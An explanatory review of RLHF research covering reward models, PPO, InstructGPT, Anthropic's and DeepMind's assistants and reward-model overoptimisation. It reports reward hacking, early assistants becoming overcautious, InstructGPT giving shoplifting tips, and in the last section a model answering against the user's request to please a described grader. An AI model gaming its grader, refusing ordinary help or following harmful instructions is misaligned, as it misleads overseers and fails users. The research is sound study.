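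On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the whole training set, the estimated agreement between raters and researchers was 73%. Guessing would give 50%, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for four-way choices. In 2019, raters had agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other, but here the two rates were similar. These raters' preference for a summary is therefore decent evidence that it is good by the researchers' standards, though other readers may have different standards.

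The models resembled GPT-3 and had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. Each had first learned to imitate Reddit users' summaries. In a direct test, models earned clearly more reward when the critic had its own network than when it shared one with the policy.

Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. They preferred the larger preference-trained model's summaries about 70% of the time. When raters scored summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the larger model's summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries and 20% for those of an imitation model of the same size. The larger model's biggest advantage was in coverage, or how much of the post's important information a summary includes. Its summaries shared slightly fewer two-word phrases with the post than the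 imitation model's did, so it had not gone back to copying.

The model also summarised news articles well without any training on news. Its average score was 5.25 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its summaries were just over half as long.

In his interview, Schulman said that data quality often matters more than details of the algorithm. The contrast between the two projects fits this view but does not isolate the effect of data quality, because Stiennon and colleagues also used much larger models, always started from imitation, and separated the critic from the policy.

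The comparison with imitation is also uneven, because Reddit users write their summaries casually, while the raters spent thousands of hours on careful judgements. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have had to pay people to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries and then train a model to imitate those summaries, which they considered too expensive. The experiment therefore shows that human feedback works better than imitating Reddit users, but not whether it works better than imitating skilled writers.

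### Correcting for length

The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries than the imitation models. A longer summary can cover more, so raters may have rewarded length itself. To separate the two effects, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula to the comparisons that amounts to the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + c \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

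Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the overall strengths of the two policies, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two summaries, and $c$ measures how strongly raters favour length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of how often raters would prefer policy A if both policies wrote summaries of the same length. This adjustment lowered the estimated preference for the larger model's summaries over human ones from about 70% to about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of the larger model's advantage over the imitation model of the same size.

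The correction is only approximate because it applies the same $c$ to every policy, as if extra length helped them all equally. On news articles, 100 extra characters were associated with a gain of 1.28 points for the smaller feedback model but 0.14 for the human-written summaries. The correction may also remove some real quality, since a longer summary often contains more of what a reader needs.

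The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. The researchers asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits. When the edits shortened a summary, the larger reward model preferred the new version only about 65% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. Schulman said consistent biases like this worry him more than random noise. A large noisy dataset can be as good as a small clean one, but if raters always favour long answers, the model becomes verbose unless the instructions tell raters to reward brevity.

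Other tests of the reward models gave mixed results. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But the smaller one usually gave a higher score to a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. It had probably learned this from the many posts in the dataset that do ask for advice.

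### Too much optimisation

To test how far they could trust the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, with progressively weaker KL penalties. At first, people liked the summaries more as the predicted reward rose. Then they liked them less even as the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's judgements. Researchers later fitted formulas to this pattern in experiments with simulated judges.

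The final policies had moved 14 and 18 nats from their starting models. The researchers illustrated the failure with summaries from a policy that had moved 250 nats. ROUGE has the same weakness. When the researchers optimised ROUGE by drawing many summaries and keeping the one with the highest score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned rewards.

The same procedure also works with a reward model and does not require training the policy. At equal average reward, people judged the summaries it selected about as good as PPO's, though PPO had moved further from the original model in KL divergence. But a model trained with PPO needs to write only one summary per post, whereas this procedure may need hundreds.

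Training the larger model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 32 graphics processors running for ten days. The project needed far more computing power and human labour than the Atari experiments of 2017.

### An open reproduction

OpenAI released the comparisons but not its training code. Huang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, for their 2024 reproduction and published everything. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each with different random seeds, and used a single learning rate throughout instead of searching for the best one at each stage.

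Larger models again performed better. As the reward models increased in size, they correctly predicted 63%, 67% and 69% of human choices in held-out data. The summaries also improved, and the best model with 6.9 billion parameters beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. But GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, so this figure can't be compared with the 70% that OpenAI's larger model achieved with human raters. The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on fewer than half of the comparisons, so the policies trained against them were optimised for preferences that differed from the judge's, even apart from the two runs that ended in summaries without spaces.

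Length again complicated the results, because PPO's summaries were longer than the imitation models' and GPT-3.5 preferred them more often the longer they were. PPO still beat imitation at every length, which supports Stiennon's conclusion with a different judge.

Huang and colleagues also found that the reward models were most accurate on choices that OpenAI's raters had marked at either end of a confidence scale from 1 to 9. The largest model was right 80% of the time on choices marked 1 and 77% on those marked 9, but less than 60% on those marked 4 or 6. They took 1 to mean very low confidence and could not explain the result. But Stiennon's raters used the scale to show both which summary they thought was better and how sure they were. Both ends therefore presumably mean near certainty, and the reward models did worst where people were least sure.

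The paper lists 25 implementation details, one of which concerns the token that marks the end of a text. Many programs also use this token as padding to make all the texts in a batch equally long, and ignore padding during training, so the model never learns to end a summary and often keeps writing. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

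Huang and colleagues tested one of the PPO details, reward whitening, by training with and without it. Whitening divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often, but at equal lengths the two versions did about equally well. The researchers did not remove the other details one at a time, so their results don't show which of those were necessary.

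## Experiments on instruction following and dialogue

Every prompt in the summarisation experiments asked for a summary, so raters could judge all the responses by one standard. A general assistant also gets requests for poems, code and advice, and a rater must first work out what the user wanted. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind took on this broader task. They kept the main steps of the earlier method and mainly changed the prompts, the raters' instructions and the scale.

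### InstructGPT

OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, in March 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same three stages as for Stiennon's summarisers. They trained the models to imitate answers that people had written, fitted a reward model to people's rankings of different responses, and then trained the models with PPO.

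About 40 contractors wrote the answers and ranked the responses. They first had to pass a screening test, which checked whether they noticed sensitive text and whether their rankings matched the researchers'. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Customers had seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the contractors wrote some to train the first version of InstructGPT.

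| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | Nothing |

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model met the same response again and again at different points in training, and it overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses:

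$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses, and the sum runs over all pairs in which the contractor ranked $y_w$ above $y_l$. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Processing all of a prompt's pairs together also saves computation, because the reward model scores each response once instead of once per pair.

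The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. A larger reward model might have predicted people's choices better, but its training was less stable. It would also have required an equally large critic for PPO, because the critic starts as a copy of the reward model.

During PPO, each model wrote 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt, in batches of 512. PPO went through each batch only once, in eight gradient steps. Clipping has no effect at the first step and only seven more follow, so it probably mattered less here than it does when PPO reuses a batch many times. Training the largest model this way took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

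### What people preferred

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. This comparison favoured InstructGPT because GPT-3 had only learned to continue text. Given an instruction to write a story, it might continue with more instructions of the same kind. The researchers therefore also tried GPT-3 with a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions, which they chose through a small competition among themselves. Raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this prompt.

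InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% versus 41% of the time) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt.

Some of this improvement came from imitation alone, since raters preferred the supervised model to GPT-3 even with the special prompt. But they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time, so the later stages added a good deal. This figure measures the combined effect of the rankings, the reward model and PPO, so it doesn't show that PPO was the best way to use the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues mention simpler methods they had not tried, such as imitating only some of the ranked responses.

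Training on real customer prompts also mattered. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Such collections consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, like classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while about 57% asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

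InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following instructions, including harmful ones. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful reply, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. It also gave tips when asked how to steal from a shop. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

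The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking responses to train InstructGPT, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. They suspect that the model hedged too much on simple questions because they had also told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts.

### The loss on standard tests

PPO made the models worse at some tasks that GPT-3 already did well. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

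| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The researchers call this loss an "alignment tax", and worry that it would tempt developers to use models without such training. Their remedy, in the last column, was to keep training the model on ordinary text from GPT-3's original dataset during PPO. They added a term to the objective:

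$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is a weight, set to 27.8, and $x$ is a piece of text from the original dataset. Each gradient step combines PPO's gradient with an ordinary language-modelling gradient. Training used eight texts from the dataset for every response the model generated, which doubled the training time. Raters liked the resulting models about as much as those trained with PPO alone. "InstructGPT" normally means this version. It regained most of the lost performance, but without worked examples in the prompt its SQuAD score was still 59.9, compared with 64.3 for GPT-3.

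Strengthening the KL penalty instead, to hold the model closer to where it started, didn't restore the scores in tests on the smallest model. Even a penalty 100 times stronger than usual wasn't enough, and it lowered the reward a lot. This is probably because the penalty measures drift only on the model's responses to customers' prompts. A model can stay close to its original behaviour on those prompts and still get worse at translating French. The original dataset covers a far wider range of text.

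### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

A month after InstructGPT, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported on a conversational assistant with up to 52 billion parameters. Workers chatted with it about whatever they liked. At each turn they picked between two replies, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose.

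The workers compared the assistant's replies in two separate tasks. In one, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the assistant into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful reply, which let them explore how badly it could behave. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They selected workers by how well they wrote, without checking their choices. When the researchers checked later, they agreed with the workers only 63% of the time, compared with 77% for Stiennon's closely supervised raters on one set of comparisons.

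To train this assistant, the researchers took a prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful assistant and trained the model to behave without the prompt as it would with it, rather than having people write example answers. They then used PPO with a KL penalty weight of only 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's. Even at a divergence of 100 nats, this penalty lowers the reward by only 0.1, and the researchers suspected it was unnecessary.

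Anthropic's results on standard tests differed from OpenAI's. Its small models got worse after training, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except a trivia test, even though Anthropic did not mix in pretraining text. The two teams used mostly different tests, but both used HellaSwag, on which OpenAI's largest model did worse after plain PPO. Learning from demonstrations may partly explain the difference. OpenAI's model had already lost five points on HellaSwag after this supervised stage, which Anthropic skipped.

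### Fresh comparisons every week

A reward model becomes less reliable as the replies get better. Most of its training data compares mediocre replies, and two good ones are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model for the project predicted 74% of people's choices between replies from the original model. Its accuracy fell to 70% for replies that an earlier reward model had scored as the best of several, and to 67% for replies from models trained with PPO.

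To get more comparisons of good replies, Bai and colleagues had workers compare replies from their latest PPO-trained models. About once a week, for five weeks, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. PPO tends to make a model's replies less varied, so they showed workers several versions of the model at once.

Workers clearly preferred the resulting assistant, but it had also been trained on more data and with better settings. To control for this, the researchers trained two assistants with identical settings, each on about 44,000 comparisons. The first used only comparisons of the original model's replies, while the second drew equally from all three sources. Workers preferred the second, so comparisons of better replies are more useful for training. This agrees with the Atari experiments, where agents needed feedback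 on their current behaviour. The test doesn't show how much the weekly PPO models contributed, because another third of the second dataset came from picking the best of several replies.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

A full answer to a question about robbing a bank is both helpful and harmful. A reward model trained only on comparisons for helpfulness predicted the choices about harm much worse than chance, and a model trained only on the choices about harm did equally poorly at predicting those about helpfulness.

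A reward model trained on both kinds could learn when each standard applied, and larger ones did this better. But early versions of the assistant still became too cautious, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. PPO had pushed the harmlessness score close to the highest the reward model had ever given, while the helpfulness score still had room to grow. This makes sense because being helpful takes many different skills, while a model can earn a good score on nearly every dangerous request just by recognising the request and declining.

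The data collection method made this worse. Workers always continued with the more harmful reply, so the later turns of those conversations contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request. The reward model could learn what to avoid, but not how to explain a refusal or talk someone out of a bad plan. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more prompts asking for ordinary help, and they recommended that others have workers choose the better reply. In their next study, *Constitutional AI* (2022), they used human comparisons only for helpfulness and had an AI system judge harmlessness.

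Some conflict remained. Workers who judged only helpfulness preferred an assistant trained for that alone, but it was also far easier to provoke.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues also noticed a regularity in their training runs. For much of each run, the reward rose in a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

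$$r - r_0 \propto \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

They explain this by assuming that training changes the policy only slightly, moving it a small distance $t$ in some direction. The starting model has not been trained for this reward, so it isn't at a maximum of the reward, and the reward rises in proportion to $t$. The divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum and grows in proportion to $t^2$. The reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence. If a gain of 1 point requires a divergence of 2 nats, a gain of 2 points requires 8 nats and a gain of 3 points requires 18.

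The researchers speculate that along the straight part of the line, training only makes some of the model's existing behaviour more common, and that new skills would show up as a departure from the line. They also hoped to use the line to predict, from a small model's training run, how a large model would respond to training.

The researchers tested whether the rising score reflected real improvement by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the score from the reward model used in training became higher. Larger reward models were more robust. This check can miss errors that both reward models share. When workers judged successive versions of the assistant directly, they found less improvement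 than the scores predicted.

### DeepMind's assistants

DeepMind built two assistants in the same year, and trained both with A2C, the algorithm from the 2017 Atari experiments, instead of PPO.

GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, answers questions using Google Search and supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite's reward model on about 33,000 comparisons. They then measured how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported by its quotation, both for the model's first answer and for the one the reward model scored highest among many.

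| Model | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 75% | 67% |

Reinforcement learning improved first answers by about ten points on both sets of questions. Choosing the best of 64 answers helped more, but it multiplies the computation needed for every reply. It is unclear from the table whether reinforcement learning still helps once the system picks the best answer, because each set had only about 120 questions and every figure is uncertain by about seven points.

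The reward model also helped decide when GopherCite should decline to answer. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, over 90% of its remaining short answers and over 80% of its explanations met the standard. But it didn't become more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters had judged whether the quotation supported the answer, and a quotation can support something false, such as one from a page about a fictional world.

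Sparrow, with 70 billion parameters, followed in September. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In another, they tried to make Sparrow break a single given rule. One reward model learned to predict the raters' preferences, and another learned to estimate the chance that a conversation broke a given rule. The training reward combined the two, whereas Anthropic had used a single reward model.

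Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in only 8% of attempts. An experiment with different rewards reproduced the conflict that Anthropic had found. Training on preferences alone made Sparrow's replies more popular but led it to break more rules, while adding a reward for following rules reduced the violations and kept most of the popularity. After training, Sparrow was still easy to lead into using stereotypes and giving medical advice, partly because the researchers had collected less data on rules that might distress raters.

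Glaese and colleagues also tried V-MPO, a more elaborate algorithm than A2C, but it used more computation without significantly improving the results. These projects show that a capable assistant doesn't require PPO, but not which algorithm is better, since nobody compared A2C with PPO on the same assistant. The two algorithms may also have differed little in practice, because InstructGPT's version of PPO used each batch only once, as A2C does.

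### Whose preferences?

About 40 contractors provided the human feedback used to train InstructGPT, and about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. One could object that these models learned only the preferences of a few dozen people.

Ouyang and colleagues tested part of this objection. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by people in the group left out. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted the choices of people they had not learned from nearly as well as another contractor's choices would have. The researchers also hired new raters, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, and found that they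 preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the contractors did.

So the models learned more than the quirks of individual raters. But the new raters came through the same two hiring companies, so the tests can't rule out that the models learned a taste shared by all such workers. In a survey that 19 contractors answered, three quarters were under 35, and more than half described themselves as Southeast Asian. Almost all the data was in English. For most comparisons the researchers asked only one person, so they couldn't see where people disagreed.

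The researchers largely accept the wider objection. They write that they trained InstructGPT to suit the contractors, themselves (since they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases) and OpenAI's customers, who supplied the prompts. The first people on the waiting list for access were OpenAI employees, which made the customers more likely to come from the company's own networks.

The researchers' influence may be the largest of these. OpenAI screened for contractors who ranked responses as its researchers did. Menick and colleagues were stricter, taking training data only from raters who agreed with them on at least 85% of test comparisons. In the later delivery game experiment described above, teaching people a criterion changed which clips they preferred. High agreement among trained raters is therefore weak evidence that the public would agree with them.

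Raters also have less control over some traits than the objection assumes. Bai and colleagues found that their assistant linked occupations with men or women in much the same way as the model they had started from. Glaese and colleagues found that their training made Sparrow better at following rules but could strengthen biases that appear only across many replies. A rater who compares single replies cannot notice such patterns.

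Ouyang and colleagues doubt that any single model could suit everyone. They suggest training models that different groups could adapt to their own values, and giving more weight to the people whom a reply affects most. Bai and colleagues propose that an independent organisation collect the comparisons, and that a wider range of people decide how it does so. Neither team tried its proposal.

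## Experiments with a simulated judge

When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisers more strongly against a reward model, human raters eventually liked the summaries less. Each measurement needed new human judgements, so the team could make only a few. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large reward model, which let them trace the whole curve of summary quality as optimisation increased. Unlike the synthetic judge that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which applied a programmed reward, this model had been trained on human judgements.

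### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for people and called it the gold reward model. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold model scored the results, so the researchers always knew the true quality.

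These measurements are quick enough to make in very large numbers. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a later experiment with the same design, Coste, Anwar and colleagues drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring all 12.5 million, far too many for human raters to read, took about 700 hours on one graphics processor.

The design leaves out human error. The gold model is right by definition, so a response that fools a rater can't count as a failure. Gao and colleagues consider this their main limitation. They also warn that reward models may make similar mistakes, in which case a proxy would match the gold model more closely than it would match people.

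### The curve and its peak

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small proxy gave the highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it gave the highest score to a sentence about a tornado. That sentence's proxy score was almost four times the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

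Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The average gold score, set to 0 at the start, follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain.

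To find the peak for PPO, we set the slope, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, to zero. This gives $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.2 (invented values). The peak is at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, or 55 nats, with a gold score of 1.48. By 200 nats the score has fallen to 0.99, and at about 400 nats the model is no better than when it started. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ by a tenth, to 0.18, moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gold score there to 1.86.

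Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (10 nats). The PPO formula is less certain, because it has an infinite slope at the start, which can't be right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

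With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and later. For PPO, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size of proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Going through the same data four times had none of the benefit of using four times as much data. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

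Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the proxy's scores. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, and both follow bell curves, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is only 1 point above average in quality. This noise slows the improvement but can't reverse it, so the decline after the peak must have another cause. The researchers think the main one is that the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer makes answers better.

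### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect as stopping early. This suggests that a penalty can keep a model from going past the peak gold score but can't raise that peak. The researchers caution that the result may be sensitive to PPO's settings.

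They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. PPO needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the responses and to over-optimise them. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a slightly higher peak.

### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and derived an upper limit on the gain in quality:

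$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because comparisons give information only about the responses in them, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with the number of draws. When $p = 1$ and $K$ is unlimited, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 24%. The formula also implies that $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

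In the experiments, the peak gold score rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. $\log M$ fitted that proxy nearly as well, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the larger proxies better. Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighting of a fixed set of responses, so it is not yet known whether PPO behaves the same way.

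### Ensembles of reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models give a bad response a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 6. The average is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the third method, with a multiple of 0.5, gives 0.

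To imitate human disagreement, they also ran tests with a quarter of the labels wrong. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The single models had passed their peaks by the end of optimisation, so the gain over a single model stopped at its peak would be smaller. When labels were noisy, averaging still allowed over-optimisation, while the two cautious methods prevented it. With PPO, even the cautious methods needed a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but a small weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

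Ensembles did less well on real human comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. On ordinary test data for summaries and dialogue, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both beat single reward models.

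Neither kind of ensemble stopped the policy from exploiting errors that all five members shared. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. An ensemble can remove errors that come from chance in training, but not errors that come from the comparisons themselves. The label errors in Coste and colleagues' experiment were random, so it couldn't reveal this limitation.

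Taking the lowest score is also a problem because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the lowest score may just come from the model with the lowest zero. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### Fresh labels and demonstrations

Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model during a run. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score should be $\beta d \log k$ higher than without retraining. In the invented example, four rounds would add about 2 points to the peak score of 1.48. The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that each round starts from the previous round's policy.

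In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of PPO with small models. In each round, a gold model compared responses that the latest policy had given to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had diverged by about 200 nats, and it eventually became negative. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large divergences, as long as each round restarted from the supervised model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

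Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Part of that benefit must come from having more data, but fresh comparisons also help, since a reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts did much better than the first one, which had the same amount of data.

Training worked badly when each round started from the previous round's policy, the setup Gao and colleagues had assumed. Policies that had over-optimised in an early round often failed to recover even with a better reward model, apparently because their responses had become too uniform for training to find improvements.

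Demonstrations offer a way to stop without finding the peak. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to match the score of a human-written example instead of maximising its own:

$$R(x, y) = -\left(r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{demo}})\right)^2$$

If the demonstration scores 2, a response that also scores 2 earns 0, and one that scores 5 earns −9. The experiments used movie reviews and summaries, with another language model as the judge. On movie reviews, a model trained using PPO without a KL penalty earned nearly the highest possible reward, but the judge rated its text as almost completely unnatural. Matching the demonstrations' scores avoided this and performed about as well as PPO with a carefully tuned penalty. The method therefore saves tuning but doesn't clearly improve quality.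 It also doesn't reward the model for outscoring the demonstrations, which is a drawback if people can judge good work better than they can produce it.

### Training a new policy from scratch

Ibarz and colleagues had found that reward models from successful Atari runs could fail when used to train new agents. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues investigated why, using the simulated robot Half-Cheetah and a synthetic judge. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. With more practice, the original agent performed better, but new agents trained on its finished reward model performed worse.

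The likely reason is that a well-practised agent produces mostly good clips. The reward model is then trained on few examples of the stages between flailing and running, which a new agent has to pass through. In a small grid world, the problem was that the reward model had wrongly assigned high rewards to squares the original agent rarely visited. Averaging five reward models fixed this, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. Longer practice didn't make the failures significantly worse in the grid world, so the first explanation may not apply everywhere.

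A language model should be less vulnerable, because its training restarts from a model that can already write. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. Pooling the comparisons probably helped too, since it kept the early ones, which covered the supervised model's own responses.

### Do models side with their grader?

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. A model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, even when its users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for an odd number but answered 4 when a stray block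 of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

The researchers trained two copies of each model on invented articles and memos, because a model that is simply told what the grader wants may suspect that it is being tested. One copy learned that the grader rewards one coding style and that users prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference above the users'. The conflict with users matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

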